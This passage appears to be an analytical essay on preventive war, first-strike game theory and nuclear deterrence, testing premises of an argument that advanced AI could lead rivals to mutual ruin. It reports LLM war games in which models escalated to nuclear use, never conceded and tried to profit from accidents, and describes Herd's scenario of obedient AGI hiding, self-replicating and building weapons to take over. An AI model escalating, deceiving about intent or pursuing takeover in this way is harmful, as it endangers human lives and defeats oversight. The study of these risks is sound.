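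The case also assumes that Belmark would lose almost nothing by fighting later. Suppose instead that some missiles would still get through and cause Belmark losses of 3. Belmark would then gain at most 7 from a later war, so it would have no reason to fight if peace left Arden with up to 3. That 3 is worth 2.7 today, so peace is now worth as much as 3.7 to Arden. Arden then does better by attacking only if c is below 1.3, which suggests that a rising power is easier to trust if it stays somewhat vulnerable.

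In Powell's own version, any war destroys a share d of everything in dispute, and the rising side's chance of victory grows by Δ. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining side prefers to fight when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If the rising side's chance goes from 50 to 100 per cent, the declining side prefers to fight only if war would destroy less than a third of what is in dispute. Even the largest possible shift, from zero to 100 per cent, can cause a war in this model only if the war would destroy less than half.

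Some historical evidence supports the idea. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 certainly feared Russia's growing army. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because the leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks the fear made them much more willing to risk war.

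Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that large and rapid economic shifts in power are "exceedingly rare". This is reassuring about ordinary growth, which gives rivals years to adjust their terms, but less so about a shield that starts working on a particular day or an intelligence explosion.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also object that the theory does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem, short of wiping out one side. This is a serious gap for ordinary wars, which both countries usually survive. World-destroying weapons could wipe out a rival, but that would help only an attacker that survived.

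Powell also describes how rivals might go to war without any shift in power. Deterring a rival forever is expensive, and a single war might look cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that if the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. But in Powell's simplest case, war saves money only if it would destroy less than the two sides spend on arms. If they spend a tenth of their combined income on weapons, a war that destroys half of that income would cost them more than it saves.

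### Is subjugation as bad as death?

So far, the worst peace has left Arden with nothing but has not harmed it, and some defeats are much worse. Let 1 be the value Arden puts on continuing as it is, 0 the value of ruin, and s the value of life under Belmark's rule. If Arden attacks, it has a chance q of surviving free and intact, and otherwise it is ruined. Attacking is then better than submitting whenever q is greater than s.

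A government that thinks life under its rival would be half as good as freedom should attack only if it thinks it has a better than even chance of surviving the war. If it thinks that life would be nearly worthless (s = 0.05), a 6 per cent chance is enough. If premise 5 is true and the government knows it, its chance of surviving, q, is zero, and it would attack only if it considered subjugation worse than ruin. A declining side therefore fights either because it expects to keep something or because it thinks subjugation is about as bad as death.

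The British took a great risk by fighting on in 1940, but they did so in the hope of keeping their country, not because they preferred certain ruin to subjugation. After France fell, Hitler called their military situation hopeless and hoped they would come to terms. They refused. Their situation was not hopeless, as the German air offensive failed and Hitler cancelled the invasion. Powell uses the case to argue that better information does not always prevent war, since Britain had become more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

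More direct evidence comes from *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026), which surveyed 2,580 people in Ukraine between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of war strategies that differed in the territory Ukraine would give up, who would govern it, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely a Russian nuclear strike would be. Half the respondents saw a harsher version, with up to 160,000 military deaths in the next year and a nuclear risk of up to 45 per cent.

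When people could reject a Russian-controlled government, 77 per cent of those who saw the harsher version did so, compared with 76 per cent of those who saw the milder one. Raising the highest nuclear risk from 15 to 45 per cent made people only about 4 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy that carried it. They were more flexible about land. Once a Russian-controlled government was ruled out, 65 per cent still chose full territorial integrity whatever the consequences, down from 72 per cent in July 2022.

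Many people, then, will accept a high risk of a nuclear strike to avoid foreign rule. But a 45 per cent chance of a strike falls short of certain national ruin, and nobody in the survey had to choose between foreign rule and the death of nearly everyone they knew. The people most affected by the war were also more willing to make concessions, which suggests that respondents might answer differently if they faced the harm more directly.

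The respondents were also choosing whether to resist an invader. Willingness to die rather than submit makes a country dangerous to conquer, but it gives the country a reason to attack first only if the country expects to lose its ability to resist, as Arden will once the shield is up. Even then, Belmark could try to make submission tolerable by letting Arden keep its own laws and language. Arden might doubt parts of the offer and still accept it if it thought life under Belmark was likely to be better than ruin.

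The length of the subjugation should matter too. Unlike the dead, an annexed people can hope that the empire will fall one day, which is a good reason to put s well above zero. That hope is weaker if the conqueror becomes a singleton with surveillance good enough to keep it in power forever. A government that believes Bostrom on this point may reasonably see defeat by a superintelligence as worse than any earlier conquest. If it expects the victor to exterminate its people, s falls to zero and any chance of survival justifies an attack.

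A dictator who expects the victors to hang him if he surrenders is better off fighting a war that gives him a 5 per cent chance of survival, even if his people would live quite well under the new government. The victors could offer him exile and immunity from prosecution, but this is another commitment problem because he could not make them keep their word once he had given up his weapons. His fear of execution becomes much more dangerous if obedient machines replace the officers who might have refused his orders.

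If war meant certain ruin, even this dictator would have no reason to attack, because he would die whether or not he did. He would need some hope of surviving, or a wish for revenge.

### Leaders who escape the costs or misjudge them

Fearon leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm, although he considers them very important in practice. Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1 and war would do each country harm worth 0.9, but each ruler has a good bunker and counts only 0.1. If each side is equally likely to win, both rulers prefer a deal to war only if it gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas any division would be better than war for both countries. Selfish rulers alone therefore do not make war inevitable, but they rule out many deals that their people would accept, and a fairly small disagreement about who would win could rule out the rest.

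Powell shows how a ruling group might prefer war to every available deal. Suppose whoever holds power in Arden takes everything Arden has, and the governing party has a 20 per cent chance of staying in power under peace and an 80 per cent chance if it wins a war. Arden would win half the time, and the war would destroy half of what is at stake. War therefore gives the party a 40 per cent chance of controlling the half that is left, which is worth 20 per cent of the original stake. A peace deal would be worth that much to the party only if it gave Arden everything.

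Fighting is worth 0.25 to Belmark, so it would concede at most 0.75 to avoid this war. The party would have only a 20 per cent chance of enjoying that 0.75, which makes the deal worth 0.15 to it. It therefore chooses war, even though Arden as a whole would expect three times as much from the deal as from fighting. With these numbers, the party would accept a war that destroyed almost 60 per cent of everything in dispute. A party certain to lose power in peacetime would accept any war that left something to rule, but even this party has no reason to fight if the war would leave nothing.

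Leaders can also be wrong. In Fearon's framework a rational leader dislikes gambling on national survival, but he allows that Hitler may have been an exception, like a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until he has lost everything. Ordinary overconfidence is probably more common. If Arden and Belmark each expect to win with 80 per cent probability and put the cost of war at 0.2, war looks worth 0.6 to each, and no deal will satisfy both. If the true cost is 0.9 and the odds are even, war is actually worth −0.4 to each. A government that has dismissed nuclear winter could easily make a mistake of this size.

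A crisis can give leaders a chance to notice such errors, because a rival that refuses to back down may be stronger than it looked. Fearon writes that leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight during a crisis, but he knew of no clear case in which they took a rival's refusal to back down as evidence that they were less likely to win.

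## Attacking first out of fear

Premise 3 is that each actor will have reason to strike first. The governments in the last section fought over something they both wanted, or because they expected a worse deal later. A government may also attack a rival it wants nothing from because it fears the rival is about to attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known account of this fear in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The man can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot first, and the burglar can see that too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He asked whether a temptation to attack first that was too weak to start a war by itself could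 become strong enough once each side took the other's fear into account.

The story depends on the guns as well as the fear. If both men wore armour that let them fire back after a hit, each could risk waiting to see what the other did.

### Three games and one threshold

Writers on war describe such a standoff with three simple games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. People often confuse them, but fear of being attacked has a different effect in each. It makes a side more likely to attack in a stag hunt and less likely to in chicken, and it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

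In each game, Arden and Belmark choose at the same moment whether to wait or strike. Suppose Arden gets 10 if both wait and peace holds. If Arden strikes while Belmark waits, Arden gets 8, because it removes the danger but suffers some damage. If Belmark strikes while Arden waits, Arden gets −100. If both strike, Arden gets −90, because its attack destroys a few of Belmark's weapons. Belmark has the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

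If Arden expects Belmark to wait, it should wait too, since 10 is better than 8. If it expects Belmark to strike, it should strike, since −90 is better than −100. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who may chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. The expectation of peace is self-fulfilling when both sides share it, and so is the expectation of war.

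Let p be the chance that Belmark strikes. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p to Arden, or 10 − 110p. Striking is worth 8(1 − p) − 90p, or 8 − 98p. Striking is better when 12p is greater than 2, which means p is above 1/6. A government that would much rather have peace should therefore attack once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above about 17 per cent. Just above that threshold, Belmark would not have attacked in nearly five cases out of six.

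Arden's payoff for striking while Belmark waits might be 12 instead of 8, perhaps because victory would bring territory or end the rivalry for good. Striking is then better whether or not Belmark waits, so p no longer matters. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides strike and get −90, although each would have got 10 if both had waited. Reassurance would not help, because Arden would attack even if it knew Belmark was harmless.

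If Belmark is certain to retaliate, the 8 falls to −90. Striking then gives Arden −90 whatever Belmark does, while waiting is still worth 10 − 110p. Striking is therefore better only if p is above 10/11 (about 0.91). The game is still a stag hunt, but a government should strike only if it is almost sure the other will.

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. The worst result is that neither swerves. To turn the standoff into chicken, suppose that striking a waiting rival is worth 12 and that a country gets −80 if it is struck and doesn't fire back, perhaps because the enemy then spares its remaining cities. If Belmark is going to strike, Arden now does better by waiting. Striking is better only when p is below 1/6. The danger in chicken comes from each side's confidence that the other will give way. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, seems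 to have thought of the Cold War as a series of such contests.

| Game | Both wait | Strike a waiting rival | Wait while rival strikes | Both strike | Striking is better if the chance of attack is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 10 | 8 | −100 | −90 | above 1/6 |
| Stag hunt with sure retaliation | 10 | −90 | −100 | −90 | above 10/11 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | −100 | −90 | anything |
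| Chicken | 10 | 12 | −80 | −90 | below 1/6 |

In a stag hunt, Arden does better to strike when p is above g/(g + h), where g is what it gives up by attacking a rival that would have waited, and h is what it saves by attacking a rival that was going to strike. In the basic stag hunt, g is 2 and h is 10. With sure retaliation, g rises to 100 and h stays at 10. In the first section's example, g was 80 million lives and h was 20 million, so the threshold was 80 per cent.

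By this formula, a more destructive war may not make a government less willing to strike first. Suppose war becomes ten times worse, so that Arden gets −1,000 if it waits while Belmark strikes and −990 if both strike. The threshold stays at 1/6, because g is still 2 and h is still 10. In the bargaining models, a more destructive war made almost any deal better than fighting. But a government that thinks war may come anyway is comparing two disasters, and making both worse by the same amount does not weaken its reason to strike. Greater destruction deters it only if its own strike would cause destruction that waiting might avoid.

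### How fear feeds on itself

The formula takes Arden's estimate of p as given. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of doubt, using ancient Sparta and Athens as an example. Mistrust is uncertainty about the other side's aims or strength, such as whether the Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. Misperception is a faulty view of what the other side did, as when Sparta mistakes a junior Athenian commander's aggression for official policy. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side has seen or how much it now trusts you. Athens might build ships to keep things as they are and assume Sparta understands this, when Sparta sees the fleet as a threat.

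Better intelligence about weapons might reduce mistrust, but it would do less to reduce misunderstanding, because Arden would need to know what Belmark believes about Arden. Doubt about those beliefs lets the fear Schelling described grow.

Mutual fear can stop growing before it justifies an attack. Suppose neither government knows the other's payoffs exactly, and each has a 5 per cent chance of attacking through malice or error. If each extra percentage point of fear adds half a point to a government's chance of attacking, the total chance is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which adds up to 10 per cent. That is below the 17 per cent threshold, so a government with the basic stag-hunt payoffs should still wait.

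If the chance of malice or error is 9 per cent, the same process raises it to 18 per cent, which gives such a government reason to strike. Half of the danger it sees is a reaction to its own fear. If each point of fear adds at least one more point, the total can rise all the way to certainty, so even a tiny initial fear could end in war. How strongly governments react to small signs of danger therefore matters a great deal. A rule that forces a day's delay between an alert and a launch could prevent a war even if it did nothing to reduce malice.

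### A safe first strike

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a level of technology that would make this kind of fear much more dangerous. At this level, which Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and, in the "semi-anarchic default condition", have incentives to do so. That condition is roughly the present world, in which governments can't reliably prevent serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate on vital security questions, and people have very varied motives. Devastation means killing at least 15 per cent of humanity or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is lower than extinction, and a large nuclear war could well reach it.

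Bostrom's main example is called "safe first strike". He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and warheads were more fragile, so that one explosion could destroy others over a much wider area. In this scenario, neither side could detect a launch in time to fire back before the missiles landed. The side that struck first would have destroyed the other and survived almost unharmed. Bostrom thinks mutual fear could then easily have set off a rush to all-out war.

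To have an incentive to strike first, a government would only have to believe that it would survive. Bostrom points out that war planners at the time largely ignored nuclear winter, so a government could have had this incentive without knowing that the smoke from its attack might ruin it too.

Safe first strike is a stag hunt with a low threshold. Bostrom also describes a case closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a nuclear attack brings great economic gains, perhaps because new manufacturing technology has made raw materials valuable enough to seize. His definition covers both cases, although they call for different remedies. If Arden's only motive is fear, Belmark can protect itself by proving that it isn't about to attack, but if Arden wants Belmark's mines, such proof might even encourage Arden to attack.

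In a Type-2a world, even an actor that is neither mad nor suicidal could have reason to attack. Bostrom says that a handful of actors having the means would not be very alarming if only one in a million potential attackers would actually launch. A motive that would lead ordinary governments to launch, such as the wish to forestall an attack, is far more worrying.

The example is imagined history, so it cannot show that such a technology will appear. Bostrom regards the wider hypothesis, that some level of technology would by default devastate civilisation, as an open question. There is some historical evidence, however, that governments respond to the incentive to attack first. American war plans leaned much more towards a preemptive strike in a crisis before the mid-1960s, by which time both superpowers had fairly secure forces for retaliation. But no war followed, so the incentive did not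 outweigh everything else that held the government back.

### Obedient AI in several hands

AI could create an incentive to attack first even if nuclear weapons didn't change. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) assumes that engineers manage to build AGI that obeys its owners. Herd expects them to aim for this because the people in charge of AI projects like power, and because it looks easier than building AI that acts on good values of its own.

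The first owner could in principle keep everyone else from getting such an AI. Herd calls this a pivotal act. But if progress is fairly gradual, he expects the first AGI to be too weak to do it cleanly. It would have to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their software, then set up elaborate monitoring for new ones. The attempt might fail or set off a nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try.

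Several owners would then have AIs that can improve themselves. Any owner could order an AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, raise its own intelligence and invent weapons until it had one that worked. Herd thinks the first to do this would probably win. He describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players.

"Non-iterated" means the players meet only once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an attacker can expect punishment in later rounds, which may be enough to deter an attack. In Herd's scenario, the losers cannot punish the winner later, because the winner has disarmed or killed them.

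The owners may not all be in a prisoner's dilemma, though. An owner who wants to control the future would value victory more than peace, as in the version where striking a waiting rival is worth 12. But an owner who would be content with a share, and would hate to kill millions of people, would value peace more. That owner faces a stag hunt and has reason to attack only if the chance that a rival is planning an attack is above the threshold. A few ruthless owners, or the suspicion that there are some, could therefore lead the others to attack first.

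One commenter objected that Herd's claims conflict. If the first attacker wins for good, it must have stopped everyone else from building a rival AI, so its attack was a pivotal act and such acts can't be that difficult. If the attacker can't stop them, it hasn't really won, because someone will displace it later.

Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult. If the only available pivotal acts are bloody, people may put them off until only bloodier ones are left. He was more worried that decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor would tend to attack first and then control the future.

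The reply makes the outcome look worse, but that outcome is still not self-destruction. If the first attack wins, the rivalry ends with one ruler, perhaps a very cruel one. Herd's argument gives considerable support to premise 3 but undermines premise 5, that nobody can win cleanly.

Attacking first would lead to mutual ruin only if the attack went wrong. Two owners might attack at almost the same time, an owner might overestimate his AI, or the victims might discover the attack while they still had nuclear missiles. Herd also mentions an attacker who uses faked messages to set off a cascade of nuclear launches. He could wreck his own country too, and would have to be willing to rebuild civilisation from whatever was left.

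The argument also requires that someone can build factories and weapons in secret, and that attack beats defence once they are ready. Neither is certain. Herd's footnote on methods of takeover ranges from drone attacks on data centres to making the sun explode, which suggests that nobody knows much about what the weapons would be.

Another commenter pointed to a proposal for sharing the enormous wealth that AI could create, and Herd agreed that this would reduce the urge to strike first. The payoffs support this, since raising the value of peace from 10 to 20, with a successful strike still worth 12, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a threshold of 44 per cent. Herd doubted that sharing wealth would satisfy every "malcontent" who might get hold of such an AI. After the discussion, he also changed his forecast to say that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a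 pivotal act before AGI spread, even at some risk. He hoped they would do so together by enforcing a worldwide moratorium.

### First strikes in the laboratory

Economists have tested how people behave in such standoffs with games played for money. In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), two players built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far, could earn much less in future and could not deactivate the attacker in return.

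Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to distinguish spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. That fear wasn't entirely foolish, because a frightened opponent can do as much damage as a spiteful one. Mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019), Abbink, Dong and Huang also used a first-strike game to study escalation.

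A simpler game could isolate fear more directly. Pressing a button would cost a player a little money, cost the partner much more, and remove the partner's ability to do the same. If neither presses, both keep all their money, so a player who expects the partner not to press has nothing to gain by pressing. In a second version, only one player has a button, so that player has no attack to fear.

If people attack mainly out of malice, this should make attacks more tempting, because attacking is now completely safe. But if they attack mainly out of fear, as Schelling's account suggests, attacks should nearly stop. Abbink and de Haan found fear without nastiness, which suggests the second result.

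The share of players who attack in such games can't be used to estimate the chance that a president would launch missiles, because a player who attacks by mistake only takes a few pounds from a stranger and doesn't have to explain it to anyone. Comparing versions of a game is more informative than measuring aggression in any one of them. If removing the threat stopped most attacks among people playing for small sums, that would be a reason to think fear causes some attacks elsewhere, though no such game could show how many.

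### War games with officials

Officials and other experts also play out nuclear crises in war games, because no two states have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other.

Nobody dies in a war game, so players don't feel real fear, which could distort their choices. They may launch more readily because the horror isn't real, or less readily because they don't feel the panic that a report of incoming missiles would cause. They may also want to look responsible in front of colleagues.

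Reluctance to launch in a game is stronger evidence of how a player would act in a real crisis than eagerness is. A player who launches may only be curious about what will happen. One who refuses gives up a possible win without saving any real lives, which suggests a habit or conviction that he would probably bring to a real crisis. He might still launch if he feared an attack on his own family.

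Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that a war game is mainly a way to study how people judge under pressure and with poor information. They care as much about how and why players reach a decision as about the decision itself, so the discussion after the game is essential. For studying reciprocal fear, the useful part to record is the moment when a team decides what the other side's alert means. A game can show that competent people read the same alert in opposite ways, but not how likely a war would be to follow.

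### War games between language models

Researchers now run war games in which all the players are large language models, AI systems that produce text. In early work from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

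In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran more elaborate games, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

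At least one side carried out a tactical (limited) nuclear strike in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a full-scale strike. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 per cent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

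One of Payne's scenarios, "First Strike Fear", is close to Schelling's story. When Gemini played GPT-5.2 in it, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time a model deliberately chose that option in the tournament. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, Claude suggested in its private notes that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike, and it chose a milder action. So the same fear could lead to war or to restraint, even though the players had the same options.

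Payne also added accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model knew it had been an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. In one of these games, it had ordered an expanded nuclear campaign that it had described in its notes as "strictly limited to military targets". The opponent could see only the attack, so it misread the intent. Sometimes the model that had suffered an accident tried to profit from it, expecting its rival to now think it reckless.

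GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games and never won. In games with a deadline, it escalated that far every time and won three quarters of them. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because he built each deadline into a particular story. The instructions may also have influenced the models in the games about rising and declining powers. Their reasoning in every match included the idea that the opportunity might not come again, but this was already in the scenario they were given.

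The rules also made nuclear war less damaging than it would be in reality. Every game had a winner, and two ended exactly at the deadline with a knockout nuclear strike, so a player could win with an act that might well have ruined both countries. The tournament is therefore a poor test of how rivals would act in the situation the argument for self-destruction describes, where they know that nobody can win.

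For comparison, a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each model to recommend one action from a short list. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers on escalation recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

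The gap between 1.9 per cent and 95 per cent is partly due to the number of choices being counted. In Payne's tournament, the two players made about 31 choices between them in an average game. If each choice carried an independent 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear strike. With a 1.9 per cent chance per choice, 45 per cent of games would. Real choices in a crisis aren't independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but a small risk at each choice can still add up to a large risk over a long crisis.

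Panda and Reddie accept that Payne's work is careful but think others have drawn the wrong lesson from it. They argue that games between models provide data about models and little evidence of how people would fight. They are not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter attack. Officials' private doubts rarely get into the training data. There is also much less writing about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war.

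This explanation seems plausible, although nobody has tested it directly, and Payne offers others. He suggests that models may lack the visceral fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Tong Zhao, a scholar of nuclear policy, says in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) that models may not even understand stakes as people do. If either is right, the games leave out how the fear of death affects a leader's decision, which is what matters most to premise 3. That fear might hold her back or push her to strike first.

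Payne suggests that human restraint may be weaker than it looks and may never have been tested under enough pressure. We have only about eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons, and all the crises we can study ended without their use. His games can't settle the question, because a language model's use of nuclear weapons in a game isn't evidence that a person would use them.

The models' behaviour matters in its own right if leaders rely on them for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues note that models could still shape the assessments and options those people receive. A model that overstates the chance of an enemy attack could push a frightened president past her threshold for striking first, even if it never recommends a strike.

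Such advice might also be erratic. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three of the models became more likely to choose a nuclear option when the prompt also described the crisis as a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike, much as a frightened government probably would.

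## Whether the threat of retaliation can hold

Premise 4 is that fear of retaliation will not restrain the rivals forever, and premise 5 is that none of them can win cleanly. Both depend on what the victim of a first strike can still do. If the victim can always destroy the attacker, nobody can win cleanly, and everyone has a strong reason not to attack. If the victim can do nothing, the attacker wins without fear of retaliation.

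### What retaliation requires

Suppose Arden attacks Belmark without warning. Belmark will retaliate against Arden only if four conditions are met. Some of Belmark's weapons must survive and be able to reach Arden. Someone with the authority to use them must also survive and have a way to send the order. That person must be willing to give the order, and Belmark must know who attacked. The threat of retaliation deters Arden only if Arden expects all this beforehand. Mutual assured destruction requires the same to be true if Belmark is the one considering an attack on Arden.

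Weapons may fail to survive because the enemy has found them. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said that for a period between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. But the Navy never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

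Retaliation may fail because very few people can order it. Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that, as far as outsiders know, only the American president can order a nuclear launch. If a drone killed the president, the United States might be unable to respond until it was clear who had taken over.

Knowing who attacked is usually the easiest of the four. A satellite can detect a missile leaving a silo in Arden. But a bomb that arrives in a shipping container could have come from anyone, and Belmark might then do nothing or, worse, destroy the wrong country.

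Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter. Suppose Arden attacks Belmark, and there is a 95 per cent chance that enough of Belmark's weapons survive, a 90 per cent chance that its command survives, a 95 per cent chance that it identifies the attacker, and a 50 per cent chance that its leaders are willing to retaliate. If these chances are independent, Arden still faces a 41 per cent chance of ruin. But Arden can avoid retaliation by making any one of the four impossible.

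### Why retaliate once all is lost?

Suppose Arden's attack has killed most people in Belmark. One Belmark submarine is left, and its captain could kill 50 million people in Arden. The threat to do so might have prevented the attack, but carrying it out now would save nobody. If Arden's planners expect the captain to see this, the threat may not deter them in the first place, a difficulty called the credibility problem.

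A country's threat to retaliate is harder to believe when the attack would be on another country. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would risk the destruction of New York to defend Paris.

The simplest answer is that the captain may fire anyway, out of anger or because he has orders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens it and learns whether to launch. An attacker can't know what is in the letter, and even a one in ten chance of losing every large city is too great a risk to take for most of the things governments want.

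Schelling had another answer, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains it with his example of two climbers tied together on a mountain. If one wants something from the other, he can't credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. A government can do much the same in a crisis by putting its forces on alert or sending ships where shooting could start. It only has to convince its opponent that nuclear war might happen even if it wouldn't choose one.

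In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. Suppose Belmark values a province at 5, Arden values it at 2, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Belmark would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war to get the province, and Arden up to 2 per cent. Belmark should therefore win, even if Arden's army is three times as large. But neither side knows the other's limit, so both may run a considerable risk before one gives way. Raising the risk works only if the danger is real, so a country that does it often enough will eventually end up in a nuclear war.

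Governments can also let others decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders this authority in certain circumstances. Delegation makes killing the president less useful, and a commander under fire may be less easily deterred by the consequences of launching. But a frightened, mistaken or disobedient officer could also start a nuclear war.

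The Soviet Union went furthest to ensure it could retaliate, with a system known as Perimeter or "dead hand". Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

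Winter-Levy describes Perimeter as designed to retaliate automatically, but Schwartz and Horowitz say an official would have made the final decision. He might have refused to launch, but he would have been cut off from everyone who could tell him that the explosion the sensors had detected was an accident and that the communication lines were down for some other reason. He also could not have learned from the sensors who had attacked.

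Perimeter could have made the Soviet Union safer by letting its leaders wait when a warning looked doubtful, since they could be confident that the country would retaliate even if they died. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it couldn't deter enemies who didn't know it existed.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Some respondents read a vague threat, some an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and some an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Respondents found explicit threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automation sometimes added to this effect,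 but the evidence was inconsistent across the three groups.

This is some evidence that a government could gain by giving up control, at least when it is trying to intimidate someone. It is weaker evidence about revenge after a country's destruction, which the experiment did not cover. Automation also had drawbacks for the country making the threat. Compared with the vague threat, it made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. The public also thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental nuclear launch, but the members of parliament did not.

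Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Most nuclear powers have said that people will stay in control, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to the promise. Perimeter would presumably have met it, because there was an official in its bunker.

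### Does the bomb make great-power war irrational?

The political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known arguments that the threat of retaliation holds. Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once both sides can retaliate, neither can protect itself by having stronger forces. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make serious miscalculation unlikely because a government facing a nuclear power needs to understand only that it could lose its cities. It doesn't have to guess how well its tanks and generals will do, as it would when planning an ordinary war.

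North Korea is a good example. Fearon points out that it has less than half as many people as South Korea, 7 per cent as many as the United States, and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up, despite having a far larger arsenal.

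But deterrence covers only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war to protect. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. So even on the most optimistic account, nuclear weapons prevent some wars between great powers but still allow many others. Some statistical studies find that nuclear-armed states fight less, but other researchers have questioned their methods.

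Scott Sagan, who also studies nuclear weapons, objected that armies, navies and ministries handle these weapons, each with its own routines and interests, so a government does not act as a single rational mind. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger, or neglect the dull and expensive work of protecting weapons from attack. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he argued that backup systems can cause accidents because they make the whole arrangement harder to understand, which may well be true of Perimeter.

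Waltz and Sagan could both be right, because Waltz's argument is about what leaders will choose and much of Sagan's is about what can happen without leaders choosing it. If both are right, premise 4 is true mainly because of accidents and disobedience, and a lasting balance would need better organisations as well as secure weapons.

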